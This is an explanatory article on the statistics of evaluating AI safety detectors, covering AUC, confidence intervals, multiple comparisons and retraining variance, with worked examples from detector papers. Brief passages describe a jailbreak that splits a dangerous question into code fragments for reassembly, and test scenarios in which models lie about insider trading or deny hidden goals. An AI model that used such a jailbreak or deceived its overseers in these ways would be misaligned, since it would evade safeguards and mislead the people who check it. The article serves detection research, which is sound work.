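# How Much of the Reported Progress in AI Safety Detectors Survives Statistical Scrutiny

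## What do safety detectors claim, and how is progress scored?

Safety detectors are classifiers that flag problems in what a language model reads or writes. Language models can state falsehoods fluently and mislead users, and a determined user can often get one to help with things its developers trained it to refuse. A detector scores each prompt or response, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be hallucinated, deceptive or malicious. Papers that introduce a new detector usually compare it with older ones on the same test examples and claim progress when it separates bad cases from good ones slightly better. The gap is often a few hundredths on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

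### Three kinds of detector

Hallucination detectors flag answers that read well but are false. Suppose a user asks where the 1936 Winter Olympics took place and the model confidently replies "Innsbruck". The right answer is Garmisch-Partenkirchen, so a good detector gives the reply a high hallucination score. The application can then withhold the answer, look the fact up or pass the question to a person. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 such detectors on 17 datasets, also lists guardrails for AI agents among the uses.

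Deception detectors look for statements that conflict with what the model appears to know. In a common test scenario, a model plays a stock trader, acts on an inside tip, and tells its manager that it relied on public information. Developers would use such a detector to audit a model before release or to monitor it in use. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, tested detectors on models that have a hidden goal and deny it when a user asks.

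A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one in which the attacker splits a question about dangerous substances into pieces, hides them in code, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. A jailbreak detector would let the developer block the exchange. Commercial products already use these detectors. The research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) informed the ones Google runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

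### Where the score comes from

Most detectors in this literature are probes, text-only judges or sampling-based methods. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, adds up the products, and averages the sums over the text. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. A text-only judge is a second language model that reads the text and classifies it, which is slower and more expensive. Sampling-based methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) explains the two best known, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT.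 Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and gives a high score when they are spread over many groups. SelfCheckGPT counts how often the new answers contradict the original one.

Any method that learns from examples needs its data split into three separate parts. The training set is used to fit the weights. The validation set is used to make choices that training doesn't settle, such as which of the model's layers to read. The test set represents cases that the detector hasn't been exposed to, and only scores on that set belong in a results table. Li, Fang and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20 and keep the share of hallucinations equal in all three parts. Kramár and colleagues made the separation stricter by using harmless validation prompts unrelated to coding and harmless test prompts that were all about coding. Their test therefore also measured how well the detector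 handles distribution shift, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it is later used on. Semantic entropy has no weights to train, but choosing the number of samples still requires validation data.

### From a score to a decision

To turn scores into decisions, whoever runs the detector sets a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases (hallucinations, lies or attacks) that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases (the TPR) and the accuracy on negative cases (1 − FPR) at a given threshold.

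Take six answers. Three are hallucinated and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Three are correct and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rates depend on where the threshold sits:

| Threshold | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
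| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUC is the area under it. AUC is also the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. It is calculated as an average over every pair of one positive and one negative, where a pair counts as 1 if the positive scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 otherwise.

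The six answers make nine pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. The hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three correct answers. The one at 0.4 scores higher than the correct answers at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.6. That is eight points out of nine, an AUC of 0.89. Hanley and McNeil did the same count for one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal. The reader earned 2,642 of 2,958 possible points, an AUC of 0.893.

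AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is 0.89 in every row of the table, while TPR ranges from a third to 1. It also depends only on the order of the scores. If the top hallucination had scored 0.61 instead of 0.9 and nothing else had changed, AUC would be the same. Researchers can therefore use AUC to compare a probe with a sampling method whose scores are on a different scale, without having to defend a choice of threshold. A judge that answers only yes or no, like the ones Kramár and colleagues used, gives a single pair of TPR and FPR rather than a curve.

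The people who run a detector have to choose a threshold. *CT0* (2026) reports a jailbreak detector with an AUC of 0.966 that, depending on the threshold, catches 88.9% of attacks at an FPR of 6.7% or 95.5% at an FPR of 16.2%. Even 6.7% would be far too high for a busy chatbot, since an FPR of just 1% means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, report that their system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Its predecessor flagged 0.38%, which they considered a limit on that system's use. To stay within an FPR budget, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. With 200 harmless prompts and a budget of 5%, ten prompts score above the threshold.

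Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on the validation data. They weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues object to AUC as the main measure of a security tool because it averages over all FPRs, most of which no operator would accept. The region of the ROC plot where FPR is below 1% makes up one hundredth of the total area, so a detector could catch nothing there and still reach an AUC of 0.99. A deception probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) is a real but milder case, with an AUC of 0.979 and a TPR of 18.9% at an FPR of 1%. Measuring TPR at such a low FPR requires many negatives. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits TPR at 1% FPR for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, where one false alarm already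 puts the FPR above 1%.

Balanced accuracy prevents a detector from scoring well on an uneven test set by flagging everything. The test set in *CT0* holds 2,000 attacks and 210 harmless requests, so a detector that flagged everything would be right 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### What a claim of progress looks like

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, make a claim of the usual form. Their method, PALE, has a language model write true and false answers to order, and then scores a new response by whether its activations lie closer to those of the false answers or the true ones. They compared it with 11 baselines, the simpler or earlier methods that a new one has to beat. These are some of their AUCs for one LLaMA model on two sets of questions, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, with the new method in bold:

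| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own answer) | 0.576 | 0.731 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 |
| Self-evaluation (the model judges its own answer) | 0.818 | 0.491 |
| MIND (classifier on activations) | 0.675 | 0.747 |
| HaloScope (classifier on activations) | 0.702 | 0.761 |
| **PALE** | **0.732** | **0.802** |

PALE leads HaloScope, the newest baseline, by 0.03 on TruthfulQA and 0.04 on TriviaQA, and the paper calls the results state of the art. The table has no error bars. Self-evaluation beats PALE on TruthfulQA by 0.086. The text gives PALE's lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA as 6.5%, which doesn't match the table as either an absolute or a relative difference. The margins are smaller in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), where two rival probes, run on three models and three datasets, differ by between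 0.002 and 0.019.

### Five questions about a gain

Whether a lead of this size amounts to a better detector depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the gain exceed sampling error? Sampling error is the variation in a score that comes from having tested on these examples and not on others from the same source. PALE's TruthfulQA test used a quarter of 817 questions, about 204, and another 204 would have given every method a somewhat different AUC. The imbalance of the set matters as well as its size. Mittal and Mittal also tested on 200 questions, but one of their models got only 12 right, and the 95% interval around its best detector's AUC of 0.836 runs from 0.746 to 0.908.

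2. Does the gain recur when the authors train again? A program's random choices depend on a number called the seed, and a new seed, data split or reference set gives a somewhat different detector. The resulting spread in scores is training variance. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 seeds. Their selected design beat the plain linear probe in every resampling of those runs, but it beat another of their new designs in only 51% of them.

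3. Did both methods get equal tuning? The tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try for a method before they report its result. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the baselines with the default settings from the original papers. For PALE they compared several language models as writers of the training answers and kept the one that did best, although they found that the choice made little difference.

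4. Did researchers reuse the test set? If earlier scores on a test set guide later choices, the scores creep up without any improvement on fresh data, which is called adaptive overfitting. It can happen within one project, or across a field that reports on the same few hundred questions year after year. Careful work is not wholly free of reuse. Kramár and colleagues kept their three sets apart, yet for one comparison they varied thresholds directly on the test data, and argued that a single adjustable number could do little harm.

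5. Do the labels and data measure the thing that the paper names? In PALE's main results an answer counts as truthful if an automatic measure of its similarity to a reference answer exceeds 0.5, and similar wording is a rough stand-in for truth. Data can fail in the same way. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one published family of attacks carried the same harmful request with different suffixes, so a detector could do well by recognising that one request. They built a replacement with 850 different requests.

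A bad answer to any of these questions leaves the gain unproven, but it does not show that the gain is zero. If the interval around a gain of 0.03 ran from −0.05 to 0.11, the data would be as compatible with no improvement as with an improvement of 0.06. Some faults make a real gain look smaller. For example, labels that are wrong at random pull every AUC towards 0.5, which shrinks the real difference between methods.

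The same caution applies to critics. Mittal and Mittal call a low-compute baseline based on word overlap "statistically indistinguishable" from semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. But they had 12 correct answers on one model and 5 on the other. On the first model, the baseline scored 0.836 and semantic entropy scored 0.691, and a test too small to separate those scores cannot show that the two methods are equally good. They also found that all four of their detectors fell to between 0.46 and 0.59 on TruthfulQA. They blamed the automatic labels, which marked about 60% of the answers correct, although published accuracies for models of that size are below 30%. This gap strongly suggests that the labels were at fault, but they had not yet relabelled the answers to see whether the detectors' scores recovered.

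## How large must an AUC gain be to exceed sampling error?

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a detector's AUC on a test set and its AUC on an unlimited supply of similar examples. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured AUC. A gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if two equally good detectors would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, on fewer than 5% of test sets.

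### The error of one AUC

Hanley and McNeil give a formula that needs only the AUC (A), the number of positives (P) and the number of negatives (N):

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N) )

AUC is an average over P × N pairs, and A(1 − A) is the variance of a single pair's outcome, which is whether the positive outscores the negative. The other two terms are needed because the pairs aren't independent. Every positive appears in N pairs and every negative in P, so one unusual example affects many pairs. Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Subtracting A² from each gives the covariance between two pairs that share an example.

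Researchers who have the scores can compute Q₁ and Q₂ directly. For planning, Hanley and McNeil assume the scores follow exponential distributions, which gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

At an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. With 250 positives and 250 negatives, the numerator is 18.86 and the denominator is 62,500, so the standard error is 0.017. Treating the 62,500 pairs as independent would give 0.0014, which is twelve times too small. With 50 examples of each class, the standard error is 0.039. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many examples.

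Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, object to the exponential assumption because real scores may follow some other distribution. They quote an upper limit on the standard error that holds for any continuous distribution, √(A(1 − A)/min(P, N)), but find it too loose to be of much use. With 250 examples of each class, the limit is 0.023, while the exponential formula gives 0.017. Hanley and McNeil had also tried Gaussian and gamma distributions, and the standard error hardly changed. On their CT scans, it was 0.032 when they counted Q₁ and Q₂ from the ratings and 0.031 when they used the exponential formula. That formula is good enough for planning a test set or checking someone else's table, but anyone who has the scores can calculate Q₁ and Q₂ directly.

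### The error of a gain

A claim of progress concerns the difference between two AUCs, which has its own standard error:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two AUCs, or how closely they would rise and fall together from one test set to the next. It is usually positive when both detectors score the same examples, because a test set with many hard cases lowers both AUCs. The higher r is, the more of the sampling error cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other. Hanley and McNeil worked out this case in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), which includes a table for converting the correlation between two sets of ratings into the correlation between the two AUCs.

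With 250 examples per class and both AUCs near 0.85, a gain must reach 0.034 to be significant if r, the correlation between the two AUC estimates, is 0.5, and 0.022 if r is 0.8. If the detectors were tested on different examples, r would be 0 and the gain would have to reach 0.048. Readers can't calculate r from a table that reports only the two AUCs, so they have to try a range of values.

PALE leads by 0.03 AUC on TruthfulQA, with roughly 204 test answers. If those answers split evenly between true and false, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.035. To exceed sampling error, the lead would have to reach 0.069 if the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.5, 0.044 if it is 0.8, and 0.031 if it is 0.9. PALE's lead is too small in all three cases.

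Reaching the bar is also partly luck. If a detector's true gain is exactly 0.034 and the bar is 0.034, about half of all test sets will show a significant gain and half will not. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size the power of the test, and commonly ask for 80%. That takes a true gain of 2.8 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.96. These are the values at an AUC of 0.85:

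| Examples per class | Standard error of one AUC | Smallest significant gain, r = 0.5 | Smallest significant gain, r = 0.8 | True gain detected with 80% power, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.109 |
| 250 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| 5,900 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

Detecting an AUC gain of 0.01 with 80% power takes about 5,900 positives and 5,900 negatives at a correlation of 0.5, and about 2,400 of each at 0.8. Many published gains are about 0.01, and few of them were measured on test sets this large.

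Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Suppose the true gain is 0.01, the test set has 250 examples per class, and r is 0.5. Only about 9% of comparisons will find a significant difference. Each of those will show a gap of at least 0.034, more than three times the true gain, and about one in sixteen will favour the worse detector. If researchers publish only the significant results, many published gains will be exaggerated.

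### Three ways to test a gain

The test in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) estimates the correlation from the scores themselves, without assuming anything about their distribution. It first computes, for each positive, the share of negatives that score lower. In the six-answer example above, this share is 1 for the hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.7, and 0.67 for the one at 0.4. The test then computes, for each negative, the share of positives that score higher, which is 0.67 for the correct answer at 0.6 and 1 for the other two. Both sets of shares average 0.89, which is the AUC.

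The variance of the AUC is the variance of the positives' shares divided by P, plus the variance of the negatives' shares divided by N. For the six answers, this gives a standard error of 0.16, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.15. To compare two detectors, the researcher computes the shares for both and estimates the covariance of the two AUCs from how the shares vary together across the examples. The two variances and the covariance give the standard error of the difference between the AUCs. If the difference is more than 1.96 times its standard error, it is significant at the 5% level.

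The paired bootstrap replaces the algebra with repeated sampling. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, a widely used software package for ROC curves, do it in this way:

1. Draw as many positives as the test set holds, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the negatives.
2. Keep both detectors' scores attached to each example drawn, compute the two AUCs, and subtract one from the other.
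3. Repeat 2,000 times or more.
4. Take the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error, and divide the observed gap by it.

Dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of the bootstrap differences in AUC leaves a 95% interval. Robin and colleagues found that the bootstrap and DeLong's test agreed closely. DeLong's test is faster, but the bootstrap also works for other measures, such as TPR at a fixed FPR or the area under part of the curve.

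A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two detectors were interchangeable. The researcher first converts each detector's scores to ranks, since a probe and a sampling method may use different scales. The researcher then swaps the two detectors' ranks on each example with probability one half, recomputes the gap in AUC, and repeats these two steps thousands of times. The p-value is the share of recomputed gaps at least as large as the observed one.

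The permutation test in pROC compares whole curves instead of areas, which can give a different result. Robin and colleagues tested a neurological scale and a blood protein as predictors of how 141 patients would fare after a brain haemorrhage. They needed few false alarms, so they compared the areas where FPR is below 10%. These were nearly equal, at 3.1% and 3.0% out of a possible 10% (p = 0.8). But the permutation test over the full curves gave p = 0.004, because the scale did much better where TPR is above 90%. A developer who can tolerate only a low FPR should likewise test the difference in the low-FPR range.

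McNemar's test is the usual choice for comparing two judges that answer only yes or no, since none of the tests above suits them. It counts the examples that only one judge got right and compares how they split between the judges with an even split.

### Overlapping intervals

Two detectors' AUCs can differ by more than sampling error even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the detectors are equally good. With 250 examples per class, an AUC of 0.85 has an interval from 0.816 to 0.884, and an AUC of 0.89 has an overlapping one from 0.861 to 0.919. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the gain of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.016 and an interval from 0.008 to 0.072, which excludes zero. The separate intervals include sampling error that both detectors share, and subtracting one AUC from the other removes much of it.

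Cortes and Mohri suggest checking whether one detector's AUC falls within the other's confidence interval. This shortcut also ignores the correlation between the two AUCs. With 250 examples per class and a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 0.03 over an AUC of 0.85 stays within that AUC's interval, even though the gain is 2.7 standard errors from zero.

MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a page from a statistics program's manual, points out that an interval containing zero is evidence of similarity between two detectors only if it is narrow. To claim that a cheap detector matches an expensive one, researchers would have to name the smallest difference that matters, say 0.02, and show that the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. At a correlation of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.85, that takes more than 700 examples per class even if the observed gap is zero.

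### Five hallucinations among 200 answers

The total size of a test set is a poor guide to an AUC's sampling error if one class is rare. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six hallucination detectors on the answers of four small language models, with 50 questions from each of three domains. On commonsense questions, a detector that samples five answers and measures their agreement reached an AUC of 0.932, with a reported bootstrap interval from 0.883 to 0.976, but only 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinations.

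For 5 hallucinations (positives) and 195 correct answers (negatives), the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.079. The printed interval implies a standard error of about 0.024, less than a third of the Hanley–McNeil value. Cortes and Mohri's upper limit on the standard error is 0.11. Even with a million correct answers, the Hanley–McNeil formula would give 0.078, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the five hallucinations.

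The bootstrap interval is narrow because every resample draws from the same five hallucinations. They must all have ranked fairly high among the correct answers, so every resample gives a high AUC. The bootstrap cannot account for a sixth or seventh hallucination that might have scored low. If a sixth had ranked in the middle of the correct answers, the AUC would have dropped to 0.86, below the bottom of the printed interval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) warns of this weakness in small test sets.

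The formula also works poorly here, because adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.78 to 1.09, and no AUC can exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warned that symmetric intervals fail when the AUC is close to 1. They proposed finding the number of independent pairs that would have the same standard error, then using an interval for a proportion. Here that number is about ten, and Wilson's interval, a standard one for proportions, runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.99. This interval is only an approximation, but it gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty with five hallucinations.

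The pooled AUC of 0.932 also partly reflects a difference between models. All five hallucinations came from one model, SmolLM2, and on that model's answers alone the same detector scored 0.778. Together, the two figures imply that the detector ranked the hallucinations above 98% of the other three models' correct answers. That doesn't help someone decide which of SmolLM2's answers to trust. Cherif states that the figure depends on five positives and calls for caution, but still recommends the method for domains where hallucinations are rare.

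### Many answers to one question

The calculations so far treat examples as independent, but detector test sets often break that assumption. Researchers may sample ten answers to each question, or wrap one harmful request in hundreds of jailbreak prompts. If a question is unusually easy for one detector, all the answers to it will tend to favour that detector, so the tenth adds much less information than the first.

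A common rough correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ, from 0 to 1, is how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other. With five answers per question and a ρ of 0.5, the variance triples, and the smallest significant gain in the 250-per-class example rises from 0.034 to 0.059. In a comparison of two detectors, ρ should describe the gap between them. This ρ may be lower than the ρ for either detector's scores, so researchers have to estimate it from the data.

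A better remedy is to bootstrap questions instead of answers, keeping all the answers to each sampled question together with both detectors' scores. This requires a reasonable number of questions. Tehabsim and colleagues criticised a family of attacks in which every prompt carried the same harmful request. Those prompts form a single cluster, however many there are, so resampling them cannot show how a detector would perform on other requests.

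Dror and colleagues listed dependence as an open problem for language research in general, where test sentences often come from the same article or author. Such sentences are hard to divide into clusters. Detector researchers can define clusters more easily because they usually know which answers belong to which question.

### Twenty-two methods on six datasets

A 5% error rate applies to a single comparison. Suppose a benchmark runs 22 detectors on 6 datasets. That gives 231 pairs per dataset, or 1,386 comparisons. If all the detectors were equally good, about 69 of these comparisons would be statistically significant on average. A paper that compares one new detector with the other 21 would make 126 comparisons and report about six false positives on average, three of them in the new detector's favour.

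The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 250 examples per class, an AUC near 0.85 and a correlation of 0.5, the bar rises as follows:

| What the researchers compare | Comparisons | p-value required | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods on one dataset | 1 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| The new method and one chosen rival on each dataset | 6 | 0.0083 | 0.046 |
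| The new method and all 21 others on each dataset | 126 | 0.0004 | 0.062 |
| Every pair on each dataset | 1,386 | 0.00004 | 0.072 |

The Bonferroni correction is strict because it keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5% and ignores the overlap between comparisons that share examples. Researchers can keep the required gain small by naming the main competing method before they look at the scores. Picking the best of many variants of one's own method also inflates results, but that is a tuning problem.

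MedCalc recommends running a global test before any pairwise ones. This test extends DeLong's method to check whether all the AUCs on a dataset could be equal, but it gives only limited protection against false positives. If one of the 22 methods is plainly bad, the global test will rightly reject equality, but the other 21 still form 210 pairs, and about ten of those would come out significant by chance.

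Cherif made eight comparisons between detectors, each across nine combinations of model and domain, and marked four as significant because their 95% intervals excluded zero. These intervals were not corrected for multiple comparisons. In t-tests on the nine values, calculated from the printed effect sizes, two of the four remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons. Self-evaluation still beats both the model-based judge and the method that checks whether evidence supports each claim. The comparison of agreement sampling with the evidence-checking method narrowly misses the corrected threshold, and its comparison with semantic entropy misses by a wide margin. Even this test is too lenient, because the nine combinations reuse the same questions and so are not independent.

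### What surveys of language research found

Two surveys that predate the current detectors show how rarely language researchers addressed these problems. Dror and colleagues read the long papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference. Of 180 experimental papers, 63 reported a significance test. Of those 63, 21 did not name the test, and 6 used one that Dror and colleagues judged wrong for the data. Only 3 of the 110 papers that used several datasets corrected for multiple comparisons. Rates were higher in the association's journal, where 18 of 33 papers reported a test and 4 of the 19 that needed a correction made one.

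Three years later, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, asked whether the test sets could have detected the gains that papers claimed. They estimated power by simulation: assume a true difference and a rate of agreement between two models, generate thousands of artificial test sets, and count how many yield a significant result in the right direction. They applied this to GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests scored mostly by accuracy. For three of its datasets, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest that the test set could detect with 80% power:

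| Dataset | Test examples | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |

Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. Both percentages are predictions, because most of the papers had reported no test. Card and colleagues inferred the likely gains and rates of agreement from other published results, and their model for the gains explained about 69% of the variation. Their survey of human ratings is more direct. It found that 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer. They also checked whether small studies reported larger effects, which would be a sign of publication bias, but found only a slight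 trend that was not significant and drew no conclusion from it.

A standard error computed within one dataset covers only new examples from the same source, so it cannot show whether a ranking would change on other tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked some 55 models by their scores on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first. Similarly, a detector that significantly outperforms another on TriviaQA may do worse than it on a different set of questions.

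Detector papers still vary in whether they report uncertainty. PALE's table has no error bars, but HalluScan reports bootstrap intervals for its main results and states that its comparisons have limited statistical power.

### The case against significance tests

Some statisticians and linguists would drop significance tests. Dror and colleagues cite several of them and connect the proposal to the tests' assumption that examples are independent, which language data rarely meet. Dror and colleagues also found many papers that used "significant" to mean large or important. Labeling results only as significant or not significant also discards information, since gains of 0.033 and 0.035 get opposite labels although the evidence for them is nearly the same.

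With enough examples, almost any AUC difference becomes statistically significant. At 20,000 examples per class and a correlation of 0.5, a gain of 0.01 is more than five standard errors from zero, but it may still be too small to justify replacing a detector that already works.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reporting the gain with a confidence interval, which readers can interpret without a 5% cut-off. In the large test, the interval would run from 0.006 to 0.014, showing that the gain is real but small. With 250 examples per class, the same gain would have an interval from −0.024 to 0.044, so the new detector might not be better at all.

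Dependence between examples and multiple comparisons distort confidence intervals just as they distort p-values. An interval is too narrow if it treats ten answers to one question as ten independent cases, and picking the best of 126 intervals will exaggerate the gain. As with p-values, the remedies are to resample whole questions and to adjust for the number of comparisons, in this case by widening the intervals.

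## How much do results change when training is repeated?

A confidence interval from DeLong's test or the bootstrap describes only the trained detector whose scores were used to compute it. The bootstrap resamples the test examples but keeps the score that detector gave each one. Training the same method again would change the scores, and the interval doesn't account for that variation. Yet a paper's claim is usually about the method, which other people will train again on their own data.

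Training a detector involves several random choices. A neural network starts from random weights and sees the training examples in a random order, and changing either can lead to different final weights. The data split is also random. Some detectors compare each prompt with a stored reference set of known harmful and harmless prompts, so drawing a different set changes the scores. Tuning often tries a random selection of possible settings, so repeating it may lead to different final settings.

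### Data splits, initial weights and tuning

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured most of these sources separately on five tasks: classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE), and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They trained 200 times for each source, changing only that source. They varied the split by drawing training examples with replacement and testing on the examples left out. They varied the tuning by running three search methods 20 times each, with up to 200 settings per search.

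The data split caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much. The order of the examples caused about as much variance as initial weights, as did randomness in tuning, on average. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement on these tasks.

A new split changes the test set as well as the training set, so differences in results between splits can't be attributed to training alone. On the three classification tasks, a simple formula for the sampling error of accuracy predicted nearly all of the variation between splits, so an ordinary confidence interval already covers most of it. The experiment does not show how much the change in training examples contributed.

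Repeating everything is expensive. One hundred runs with a fresh tuning search each time took 1,070 hours, against 21 hours for 100 runs that reused the settings from one search. The cheaper runs have something in common, which limits what averaging can do. If each run has variance V and the runs have correlation ρ with one another, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of runs reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found about this limit when they varied only the initial weights, on the task where doing so worked best. Varying everything except tuning lowered the correlation, and on some tasks 100 such runs were nearly as good as 100 runs that also repeated the tuning. They recommend changing as many random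 choices as possible in every run.

### How often would the new method win again?

Bouthillier and colleagues would call method A better than method B if A wins often enough when both are trained afresh. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train both methods many times, with new random choices each time, but give A and B the same split within each pair of runs.
2. Calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
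3. Resample the pairs with the bootstrap to get a 95% interval for that share.
4. Declare an improvement if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75.

The lower end guards against noise, and the upper end guards against differences too small to matter. The 0.75 is a convention, which they chose because it separated noise from published improvements on their tasks. Here are ten invented pairs of AUCs:

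| Run | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.845 | 0.851 | −0.006 |
| 5 | 0.856 | 0.835 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.867 | 0.846 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.852 | 0.856 | −0.004 |
| 10 | 0.859 | 0.841 | 0.018 |

A wins eight of the ten pairs, a share of 0.8, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0.5 to 1. The lower end isn't above 0.5, so the result is inconclusive under the rule. If A had won 22 of 29 pairs, the interval would run from 0.59 to 0.90 and A would pass. If it had won 180 of 300, the interval would run from 0.54 to 0.66. A would then be reliably ahead, but wouldn't win often enough for the improvement to count as meaningful under the rule.

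The rule counts wins but ignores their size, which reduces its statistical power. A's average lead in the table is 0.012, and a paired t-test on the ten differences gives p = 0.005. But that test assumes independent runs, and these ten would all have drawn on the same dataset. Counting wins has the same problem, because a researcher can shrink the interval from either method almost to nothing by resplitting one dataset thousands of times, without collecting any new examples.

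Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 pairs of runs. If method A truly beats method B 75% of the time, that many pairs should miss the difference in only 5% of experiments. But their formula is for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B, while the rule compares only matched pairs. With 29 pairs, A needs at least 20 wins, and it would fall short in about 17% of experiments. About 50 pairs would reduce that to roughly 5%.

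In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements, comparing the averages of 50 runs missed about 90%, and the rule missed about 30%. Averages did poorly mostly because of the threshold, which the researchers also identify as the main problem. An improvement counted only if the averages differed by two standard deviations of a single run. A method that far ahead would win about 92% of unpaired runs, so this threshold was much stricter than the rule's 0.75.

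The rule applies only to methods that researchers can retrain. Researchers can vary only the test examples when a company sells access to a judge through an online interface.

### Earlier warnings from reinforcement learning

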